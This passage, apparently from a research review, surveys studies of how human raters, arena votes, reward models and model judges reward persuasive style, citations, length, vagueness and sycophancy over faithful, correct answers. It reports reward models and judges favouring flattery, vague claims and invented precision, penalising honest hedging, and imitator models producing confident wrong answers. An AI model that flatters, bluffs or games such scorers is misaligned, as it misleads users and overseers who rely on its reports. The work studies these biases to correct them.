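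People rated how plausible each answer was on a scale from 1 to 5. Compared with ratings from an earlier study that used no arguments, a supporting argument raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.47 points on one test set and 0.45 on the other, but lowered the average rating of right answers by 0.26 and 0.44 points. The researchers suggest that arguing for something obvious can make it seem less certain. The gap between right and wrong answers shrank from 1.76 points to 1.03 on the first test set, and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the second.

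Arguments against an answer had a larger effect. They lowered people's ratings of right answers by 1.39 and 1.08 points, even though ordinary people are as expert as anyone on these questions. When language models rated the same material, supporting arguments raised their ratings of wrong answers by 0.82 to 1.03 points, about twice as much as for people. This matters because developers often use language models in place of human raters.

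In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked 205 people to rate their trust in 40 answers, of which 30 were wrong. Every answer came with an explanation, and the styles of explanation were the same for right and wrong answers. Participants named the explanation as the basis of their trust in about 65% of cases. In those cases, average trust did not differ reliably between right answers (4.59 out of 7) and wrong ones (4.53). Participants who relied on their own knowledge were much better at telling the two apart, with average trust of 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones.

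The study had no condition without explanations, so it does not measure how much trust the explanations added. People may also have relied on the explanation mainly when they knew nothing about the subject. The researchers removed the explanations that a model judge had rated least trustworthy, so the result shows what a persuasive explanation can do but does not estimate how often chatbots write one.

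Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) included the missing condition in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed high-school graduates difficult maths and science problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Half the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation and judged whether the answers were correct.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated the explanation helpful |
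|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |

The abstract describes reasoning traces and one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative", which is a stronger claim than these numbers support. An argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 4. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so 4 points is about four judgements. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and did not raise acceptance of wrong ones. People were least likely to accept wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, but the groups were small for that comparison too.

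The last column, which bears more directly on faithfulness, shows whether participants said each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The arguments for the answer scored highest, although DeepSeek-V3, which played no part in producing the answers, wrote them afterwards. The reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote on the way to its answer scored lowest. That reasoning may not be fully faithful either, and it is much harder to read. Still, a reward based on these ratings would favour a tidy justification from another model over the reasoning of the model that produced the answer.

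### Citations in public votes

Unlike participants in these experiments, users of public comparison sites ask their own questions. They read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 such votes from a wide range of users, covering 13 models that search the web and cite what they find.

To find out which features went with winning, the researchers extended the Bradley-Terry formula:

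$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k \gamma_k\, d_k\Big).$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the overall strengths of the two models, and $d_k$ is the difference between the two answers in feature $k$, such as length, rescaled to make features comparable. The coefficient $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning. Length had a coefficient of 0.334, so if two models are equally strong, an answer that is one unit longer on this scale should win about 58% of the time. The number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209, which corresponds to a 55% win rate.

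The researchers then used a language model to check whether citations supported the claims in about 800 conversations. The model split each answer into claims and compared each claim with the web page it cited. The number of supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29, and the number of irrelevant citations had a coefficient of 0.27. One more unit of either gives an expected win rate of about 57%, so voters seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted their claims had no clear effect.

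Miroyan and colleagues inspected the irrelevant citations and found sources on loosely related topics, invented connections, and claims that went slightly beyond what the page said. Most were not obviously absurd, so a voter would have to open the page and read it to notice the problem. A reward for source support needs to detect this kind of failure, and there is little sign in the votes that voters noticed it.

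The two coefficients compare typical differences in the number of citations, so they do not show that one irrelevant citation sways voters as much as one good one. Longer answers also have room for more citations of both kinds, so length may account for part of each effect. On simple factual questions the coefficient for length was less than half as large, at 0.156, so the appeal of long answers depends on what people want to know. Votes also depend on who is voting. Three experts who looked at 100 of the comparisons agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, leaving out ties.

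### Researchers with access to the sources

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reached a different result with expert raters. Their main dataset, SciArena, contains 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, who judged answers to scientific questions and had access to the cited sources. The analysis separates the number of citations from their variety, which it measures by the entropy

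$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. An answer with four citations to four different papers has a variety of 2. If three of the four go to the same paper, the variety is 0.81, and if all four do, it is 0.

An increase of one standard deviation in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Length made no reliable difference. A second dataset, with only 169 comparisons by researchers who had or were working towards a doctorate, showed larger effects in the same directions. Variety raised the chance of winning by 11.7 points, and the number of citations lowered it by 6.5. Those raters also penalised answers by 10.1 points when citations did not match the reference list. But they strongly preferred longer answers, so expert raters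 do not always ignore length.

Expertise may help explain the conflict with *Search Arena*, because a researcher could see a long string of references as padding where a casual user sees diligence. The two studies also measured different things. Citing an additional source usually increases both the number of citations in an answer and their variety. The loss of 3.5 points applies when the number rises but the variety doesn't, often because the answer cites the same papers repeatedly. If both rise by one standard deviation, the combined effect is a loss of about 1.7 points in the larger dataset and a gain of about 5.2 in the smaller one. The difference in measurement therefore explains some of the conflict, but probably not all of it.

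How the models found their sources may also matter. In SciArena, both models worked from the same set of retrieved papers, so extra citations did not mean extra research. In Search Arena, each model searched the web for itself, so more citations could be a sign of a better search. One model, sonar-pro, won 63.9% of its contests when it could take in more search results and 57.6% when it was limited to fewer. Voters might have preferred the content from the wider search and ignored the citations. Hou and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for length and for how much of each answer's content was absent from the other.

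Access to the sources is harder to assess, because people who have access to a paper may not read it. Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the citations supported the claims. The researchers in their study disliked surplus citations, but this does not establish that they rewarded accurate ones. The penalty for mismatched references is the closest evidence, but a reader can spot a missing reference without opening any source. Settling the question would require an experiment that shows the same answers to experts and casual users, with and without the sources, and replaces some good citations with irrelevant ones.

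Four language models judged the same SciArena answers without access to the sources. The table gives the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, for an increase of one standard deviation.

| Judge | More varied citations | More citations |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma | +5.2 | No clear effect |
| Qwen | +6.2 | No clear effect |
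| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 |

All four models favoured variety more strongly than the researchers did, but they differed on the number of citations. Skywork, the only one trained specifically to score answers, penalised extra citations far more heavily than any other judge. A developer who replaces human raters with a model therefore changes which citation habits the training rewards, and the change depends on the model.

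Hou and colleagues also damaged the reference lists in the smaller dataset to test whether this affected the model judges' choices. Scrambling the words of the titles or giving papers the wrong year reduced how often the judges chose the answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses, which left the references looking normal but linked each title to a different paper, reduced it by at most 4 points, and the effect was statistically reliable for only two of the four judges.

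### Style-adjusted rankings and the Llama 4 episode

Votes of this kind also decide the ranking of chatbots on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public leaderboard that developers cite when they release a model. If voters reward style, a developer can raise a model's rank by changing only its style. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, which ran the site at the time, introduced an adjustment for length and for formatting such as headings and lists. The adjustment uses the same extended formula as *Search Arena*. It changed the ranking, and GPT-4o-mini, a small model whose high position had puzzled many users, fell.

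Suppose two models are equally strong, but one writes answers one unit longer and wins 58% of their contests as a result. An unadjusted ranking counts those wins as greater strength. The adjusted ranking attributes them to length and ranks the models equally. This is fair if voters like length itself. If the longer answers won because they were more complete, the adjustment removes credit the model earned.

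Meta's release of its open model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 showed the risk of unadjusted rankings. Meta advertised a score that put Maverick second on LMArena, but the score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation, not the version people could download. In response, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it came 32nd.

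The adjustment for style had lowered the experimental version only three places, to fifth. It may have missed most of what voters liked, such as a friendly tone and frequent emojis, or Meta's tuning may have improved the content of the answers as well. The rankings are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because the two versions differed in more than one way and Meta did not fully disclose the changes. The episode shows that tuning a model for conversation can coincide with a large rise in votes, even when the two versions share a name and a basic design.

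*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from LMArena (now Arena), later extended the adjustment to emojis and to how positive or negative an answer sounds. Arena acknowledges that the analysis "remains observational" and that a positive tone may go together with better answers for reasons it has not measured. Adding more features to the formula does not remove this problem, because answers from different models differ in many ways and any feature in the formula can pick up the effect of one that was left out.

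Even with a perfect adjustment for style, the votes would reflect only what voters think of the content, and voters are in no better position than other raters to judge faithfulness.

Hou and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on such votes can learn to rely on a feature whether or not that feature influenced voters. If thorough searches produce both better answers and more citations, the model could learn to favour answers with more citations even if voters responded only to answer quality.

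## What reward models reward: audits with matched pairs

Votes show which features correlate with winning, but some other feature may have caused the win. Researchers who audit a reward model can write the answers themselves and score as many as they like. This lets them use matched pairs, although it is hard to write two answers that differ in only one feature.

### Rewriting an answer twice

The simplest way to make a matched pair is to ask a language model to add the feature to an existing answer and change nothing else. In practice it also makes other changes, such as correcting the grammar or replacing the original phrasing with its own, and a reward model can respond to those too. *RATE* (2024) corrects for this with a second rewrite, in which the language model removes the feature from the first rewrite. The researcher then compares the two rewrites and ignores the original.

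Suppose the feature is worth $\tau$ points of reward and the incidental changes are worth $\varepsilon$ points. Then

$$r(\text{added}) - r(\text{original}) = \tau + \varepsilon,$$

$$r(\text{added}) - r(\text{added, then removed}) = (\tau + \varepsilon) - \varepsilon = \tau.$$

If the feature adds 0.2 points and the extra polish adds 0.5, comparing with the original gives an apparent effect of 0.7, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct 0.2. The incidental changes cancel exactly only if they add the same amount to both rewrites.

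### Five features tested on people and reward models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user). GPT-4o wrote and rewrote answers to 100 questions for each feature. Four open reward models, all trained on the same preference data published by the developer Skywork, scored the pairs. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority vote was taken as the human preference.

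The team reports the skew, which is how often a reward model prefers the version with more of the feature, and the miscalibration rate, which is how often the model disagrees with the human majority. A skew above 50% is not a fault in itself, because people may like the feature too.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, averaged over the five features. They disagreed with people least about lists, in roughly 15% of pairs. The reward models preferred the list 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often. The gap was wider for length, with reward models choosing the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and people in 33.7%. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. With 100 pairs per feature, each human percentage has a margin of error of up to about 10 points.

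The result for jargon needs careful reading. Reward models chose the jargon-heavy version in 47.5% of pairs, so they had no particular liking for it. People chose it in only 20.9%. If the two sets of choices were unrelated, they would disagree in

$$0.475 \times 0.791 + 0.525 \times 0.209 \approx 0.485$$

of cases, which is close to the observed rate. The reward models had failed to learn that people dislike jargon. For vagueness, by contrast, they chose the vague version about 61% of the time.

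One of the vagueness questions asked how researchers in natural language processing have studied the generation of clarifying questions. The specific answer named two families of language model, BERT and GPT, and explained that researchers train neural networks on dialogues containing ambiguities. The vague answer called the topic "a multifaceted research area" and briefly mentioned data, applications, evaluation and "ongoing challenges". People preferred the specific answer, but the reward model scored the vague one higher. A shorter example in the paper contrasts the specific "Regular exercise reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk" with the vague "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being".

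This preference matters for source support because vague claims are hard to check. A reader can look up whether exercise reduces visceral fat, but can test almost nothing in the claim that it "supports health". Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that this is why vague statements escape penalties in the training data.

Three general models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also served as judges. They chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. Replacing a reward model with a general model can therefore worsen the bias towards sycophancy even if it reduces another bias.

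### How the biases get in

A reward model learns whatever helps it predict the preferred answer. *RRM* (2024) notes that if the preferred answer is the longer one in 80% of training pairs, a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data and found imbalances of this kind. When only one of two answers used a list, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had a weak negative correlation with human preferences (−0.12 on average) and a moderate positive correlation with a reward model's choices (+0.36 on average).

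Part of this apparent amplification comes from the test itself. The responses in a matched pair may differ only in whether they use a list, while responses in ordinary data differ in many other ways too. A reward model that gave lists a bonus of 0.01 points would therefore prefer the list in every perfectly matched pair. This makes skew a measure of how consistent a preference is, but a poor measure of how strong it is.

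The link to the training data is also only a correlation in that study. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested it by changing the data. They removed every example containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. They then added pairs in which only the preferred answer had the formatting. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88%, and its preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

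*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports a similar effect as a by-product of training a reward model to prefer polite answers. The preferred answers happened to contain 37% more hedging words than the rejected ones, and the correlation between hedging and the model's preferences rose from 0.07 to 0.26. Reward models can therefore learn to favour either hedging or confidence, depending on the data.

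Zhang and colleagues also tested existing models on 200 pairs for each format, made by removing the format from answers that had it. The table shows how often each model preferred the formatted version, counting ties as half.

| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (model judge) | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |
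| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |

All four favoured bold text, but they disagreed sharply about emojis and links, much as model judges disagree about the number of citations. A link makes an answer look as if it has a source. GPT-4 Turbo preferred answers with links, which would be reasonable if it had opened them, but the test did not require a link to support the answer.

OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that its developers retrained to remove several other biases. Its preference for bold text was weaker than FsfairX's, but its preference for lists was stronger, an early sign that removing one bias can strengthen another.

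### Repairing a reward model with counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues propose a repair based on this account of the training data. They took pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, such as jargon or vagueness, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model on the original preferred answer paired with the altered rejected one. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature were enough to change the model's behaviour.

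After the repair, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. But the benefit was uneven. Disagreement with people fell by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, the only two changes whose 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. It fell by 3.4 points for length, with an interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11, and rose slightly for lists and sycophancy. Reward models had matched people's preference for lists before the repair, so weakening that preference increased the disagreement.

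In a later project, *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe why a reward model prefers one answer to another. They used its descriptions to find biases, then repaired them with counterexamples in much the same way. For comparison, they also trained each reward model on an equal amount of ordinary preference data, so the effect of the counterexamples can be separated from that of further training. The table gives the reward models' scores on RewardHackBench, which tests whether they resist superficial tricks.

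| Reward model | Before | Ordinary extra data | Targeted counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Ordinary data alone produced more than half of the improvement in every case. Targeting further improved the two older models but added very little for the newer Skywork model, which had started out more robust.

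### What the rewrites leave uncontrolled

Rewriting twice cancels incidental changes that both versions share, but not changes that come with the feature being tested. For the length test, GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which is hardly possible. In one example from the paper, the longer answer about exercise adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day, mentions resistance training and a stress hormone, and weakens "improves" to "may experience". A reward model's preference between the two answers could depend on any of these changes.

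The vagueness pairs have a similar problem. In the example about clarifying questions, the specific answer reads as continuous prose, while the vague one is organised into labelled categories. Reward models strongly favour structure, so their preference for vague answers may partly reflect the layout. The jargon pairs compare specialist language with language for non-experts, and an ordinary answer would fall between them. The paper's appendix also prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing list structure should be, presumably by mistake.

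Crowd workers judged four of the features, but the vagueness questions needed specialist knowledge, so three members of the research team judged those answers. They knew what the study was about, but this is unlikely to explain all of such a large disagreement.

He and colleagues provide a stricter test of whether a rewrite isolates what a reward model responds to. Adding the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer must raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer must lower its score. Descriptions written by GPT-4o passed both halves of the test in only 35% to 38% of cases, depending on the reward model. The best version of the specially trained explainer reached 48.4%, so more than half of the descriptions from either source were unconfirmed, however plausible they seemed. A failure can mean that the description was wrong or that the rewrite changed something else,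 and the test does not distinguish the two.

The clearest of their pairs are only a sentence long, so a reader can see everything that changed. To illustrate the biases in RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues used a prompt about a model whose accuracy should be around 70%, give or take 2 points. The plain answer is that the user can expect around 70% accuracy. One altered version repeats this in other words, and another replaces "can expect" with "should expect". A third adds that there is "roughly 80–90% confidence" in the estimate, a figure that appears nowhere in the prompt. Such invented precision makes an explanation look better calibrated but less faithful to its source. The team found these biases in a sample of 50 answer pairs, so they are candidates for further testing, and the sample does not establish how common each one is.

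### When style competes with correctness

Pairs with equal content show which style a reward model scores higher, but not whether style raises the score enough to outweigh a mistake. To test that, researchers give the wrong answer the better style.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of this kind. One prompt concerned Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. A correct answer, that it illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

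RM-Bench has a right and a wrong answer to each of 1,327 prompts, with every answer written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Pairing each right version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In three of them the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and on these even leading reward models of 2024 scored only 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing. The test is harsh because concise right answers in the chat category averaged 40 tokens and detailed wrong ones about 400, so the wrong answer could also contain much more true information.

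Researchers still use these comparisons under the name RM-Bench-Hard. *BiasReducer* (2026) combines them with two newer tests, JudgeBiasBench and Arena-StyleConflict. JudgeBiasBench covers seven superficial qualities, such as assertiveness and appeals to authority, while Arena-StyleConflict draws on public votes.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four more recent reward models, all at or near the top of a public ranking at the time, and an older DeBERTa-based model from 2023. The length test used school maths problems, each with a correct and a wrong solution of a little under 200 words. A language model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words without changing the answers. An unbiased reward model should choose the correct solution equally often in either form.

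Another test measured the effect of hedging in short answers from four question sets. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the correct answer and left the wrong one unhedged. The last column shows how much this reduced the share of comparisons that the correct answer won.

| Reward model | Correct solution wins, concise | Correct solution wins, expanded | Drop from hedging |
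|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points |

The DeBERTa model's scores did not separate correct from incorrect solutions of similar length. It appeared to do well on the expanded solutions only because it scored long answers higher. The newer models favoured short answers, and AllenAI's lost 25 points of accuracy when the correct solution was longer. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. It is reasonable for a reward model to penalise padding, but it should not score a wrong answer above a correct one because the wrong one is shorter.

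At least for these models, the claim that reward models prefer fluff is therefore out of date with regard to length. Across prompts, their rewards rise with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, but some questions call for longer answers. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation averaged about 0.1 in absolute value across all five models.

When the correct answer was hedged, however, it lost 22.6 points on average, and the newer models penalised hedging more than the old one did. In the maths test, Skywork-V2 Llama 8B scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. Between two wrong answers, the reward models usually scored the unhedged one higher. Kalai and colleagues describe this incentive to bluff.

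The effect may be smaller in longer explanations, where a single "I'm not sure" could appear among three paragraphs of reasoning. In these short answers, the hedge made up most of the text. The audits cover open reward models. Companies seldom release the reward models they use to train their own chatbots, so outsiders cannot check whether those have the same biases.

### Removing a direction from a reward model

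Fein and colleagues' repair leaves the training data alone and edits the reward model's internal calculation. A reward model converts a text into a long list of numbers, its activations, and computes the reward from them. The researchers averaged the activations for texts that have a feature, such as hedging, and subtracted the average for texts without it. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction $\mathbf{p}$ in the space of activations. For each new answer with activations $\mathbf{h}$, they remove the part that lies along this direction:

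$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that each answer has two activations and the reward is half the first plus the second. A wordy answer with activations (3, 2) scores 3.5, and a concise one with (1, 2) scores 2.5. The direction for wordiness is (1, 0), and removing it changes both answers' activations to (0, 2), so both score 2. If the second activation reflects correctness, removing the direction preserves that information.

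The method cut the average penalty for hedging from 22.6 points to almost nothing, and the repaired models still tended to score a direct answer higher when they could identify the correct one. It also reduced the loss of accuracy on expanded maths solutions, from 13.9 points to 3.1 for Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B but only from 7.5 to 5.5 for the Skywork model based on Llama. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed within one point of its original 70.1%.

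The method failed on sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases, even though they had ranked the right answer first without the suggestion. Removing the direction for agreement reduced this in many cases but also caused new errors. On one set of questions, the rate at which Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B accepted wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16%, but the rate at which it accepted correct suggestions when its own answer was wrong also fell, from 57% to 16.8%. In terms of the invented example, agreement and correctness share the same number, so removing agreement also removes some of the information about correctness.

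The method also could not handle a preference for the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to one language model, compared with the median for nine others. Subtracting the median removes general predictability, so the measure reflects closeness to one model's style rather than general fluency. Its correlation with reward was weak on average, at about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairings of reward model and language model. Some styles raised the score, while others lowered it.

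This analysis used existing answers without rewriting them, so some of the correlation may arise because certain models write better answers. If the effect is real, a model whose style the reward model favours could earn higher scores for its explanations without giving better reasons.

### Scores for mathematical reasoning

The reward models discussed so far predict which answer people will prefer. Others predict whether the solution to a maths problem is correct, so style should matter less. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested what such models rely on by removing parts of the input.

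Deleting the question changed the scores least, and deleting all the reasoning but keeping the final answer changed them most. The team also used one of these reward models to choose the best of 16 solutions. Average accuracy over four maths benchmarks was 64.4% without a reward model, 66.5% when the reward model was given the full input, and 66.1% when the question was left out. Without the question, 1.7 points of the 2.1-point gain remained.

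Xu and colleagues conclude that these models' scores depend mainly on coherence and little on whether a solution answers the question. The result also has a more ordinary explanation. A worked solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and goal, so a reader could often reconstruct the question from it. And when the researchers kept the question but altered its numbers, the scores changed a great deal, which means the reward model did compare the solution with the question.

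The experiment does show that these models depend heavily on a complete set of steps. "Causality" in the title refers to whether the reasoning follows from the question. The study did not test faithfulness, that is, whether the written steps had produced the answer.

### Judges that accept a plausible explanation

A complete set of steps can also make a wrong answer more acceptable. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* with 14 models that can read images. Each judge saw a picture, a question and a proposed answer with an explanation, and had to say whether the answer was correct. They kept the answer fixed and changed only the explanation. The picture contained the evidence, so a judge could in principle ignore the explanation.

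| Shown with the answer | Judges rejected wrong answers | Judges rejected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

An ordinary justification reduced the judges' rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 points, as much as an argument written with one of 41 persuasion techniques. Step-by-step reasoning reduced it by 13.8 points. The judges also rejected fewer right answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, and accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

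To describe it, Cai and colleagues borrow two measures from signal detection theory. If $W$ is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and $R$ is the share of right answers that it rejects, then

$$d' = z(W) - z(R), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(W) + z(R)\,],$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. $d'$ measures how well the judge separates right from wrong, and $c$ measures how strict it is. Applied to the averages in the table, a plain justification moves $d'$ only from 0.54 to 0.61, but moves $c$ from −0.46 to −0.84. The judges became more lenient and no better informed.

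In two control conditions, the judges saw text that looked like an explanation but gave no reasons for the answer. Generic text made them slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. The form of an explanation was therefore not enough to make the judges accept an answer, and the text had to give reasons for that particular answer. Persuasive explanations also had an effect on easy questions. On a set where the judges themselves could answer 93% correctly, they rejected 84% of wrong answers without a persuasive explanation and 77% with one.

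The effect was largest in small open models and weaker in most commercial ones. Two of the commercial models rejected wrong answers more often when they saw an explanation, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 2 to 6 points and GPT-5.6 Luna by 6 to 11, depending on the kind of explanation. However, Luna became more lenient on a separate dataset. Telling judges to be conservative, or to solve the question before judging, helped on average but not for every model.

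The effect on training depends on how developers use the judge. If it accepts or rejects each answer separately, its greater leniency rewards a model for adding a justification to whatever it says. If it compares two answers that both come with explanations, the leniency may largely cancel out, but the answer with the more convincing explanation still has an advantage.

Model judges also write explanations of their verdicts, and developers sometimes read these to learn why one answer won. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether irrelevant information affects such explanations. They gave five small open models pairs of summaries that the same language model had written to say the same thing. They labelled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older summarising program, and could swap the labels without changing either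 text.

The judges' explanations changed with the labels even when their verdicts did not. In those cases, the wording matched the label in about 43% of explanations from Mistral-7B and 25% to 35% from Llama-3.1-8B, but in 10% or fewer from the other three models. The paper also reports that explanations became extremely dissimilar overall, with average distances of 0.75 to 0.81. These values are hard to believe for two comments on the same pair of summaries, since 0.5 already means unrelated on the paper's scale. The figures for individual models are more informative, though the study gives no confidence intervals.

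The judges also changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time when they saw false labels and then the true ones. Tapwal and colleagues reduced this to between 5% and 22% by making each judge quote its evidence before scoring and then barring it from changing those notes. But the experiment did not establish that the quoted passages determined the verdicts.

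## What imitation alone changes: fine-tuning experiments and before-and-after comparisons

Reward models and model judges favour some styles over others, but a chatbot usually learns a recognisable style from example answers during SFT, before any reward model scores its output. The SFT loss weights every token equally, whether it belongs to a fact or to a bullet point. Imitation could therefore teach a model to write good explanations, or only to write text that resembles them.

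### Imitating ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of such data. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which answer was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

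The table shows how the style of LLaMA, one of Meta's early open models, changed with the amount of imitation data. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt.

| Feature of the answers | Before training | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT did | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph where ChatGPT did | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
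| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The models showed no gain in factual knowledge to match the workers' ratings. On Natural Questions, a test of short factual answers, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before training and 15% after it, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 17% to 10%. Part of this loss may come from a mismatch in format, because the test counts only exact matches and the training data were conversational. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect a mismatch of this kind.

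One prompt was a question about how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older method of reinforcement learning. ChatGPT and the imitator both gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary. The imitator's first point was that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, but the basic method has no critic. The researchers judged its whole answer wrong, although it looked much like ChatGPT's mostly correct one.

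Imitation can also transfer knowledge if the examples cover it. Training the same models on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT raised the scores to 22% and 27%. The broad data taught a style that applied to every prompt, but each fact in that data helped with only a few prompts.

Imitation carries a further risk when an example contains facts that the model never learned in pretraining, because it trains the model to state things it has no basis for. That would be a second cause of the bluffing that Kalai and colleagues attribute to test scoring, and it requires no grader.

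### When the style appears

Gudibande and colleagues trained their models to imitate a chatbot whose style was already established. Researchers can compare a model with its earlier versions to find out where such a style comes from.

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, had pretrained and tuned models continue the openings of human-written essays, news articles and other texts. They kept continuations of about the same length and ran them through AI-writing detectors. Pangram, the most accurate detector in their tests, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' texts and only 9.2% of the pretrained models' texts. Models wrote both sets of texts, so the detector was responding mainly to something that tuning had added.

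The tuned and pretrained models received different prompts, which explains part of the gap. With identical prompts, the tuned versions of three models still had detection rates 31 to 90 points higher than the pretrained versions.

The team then looked for the style inside the models. They removed a single direction from a tuned model's activations while it wrote, as Fein and colleagues had done with reward models. Here, the direction was the one that separates the tuned model from its pretrained version. Removing it lowered Pangram's detection rate by 73 to 98 points for seven of the eleven tuned models.

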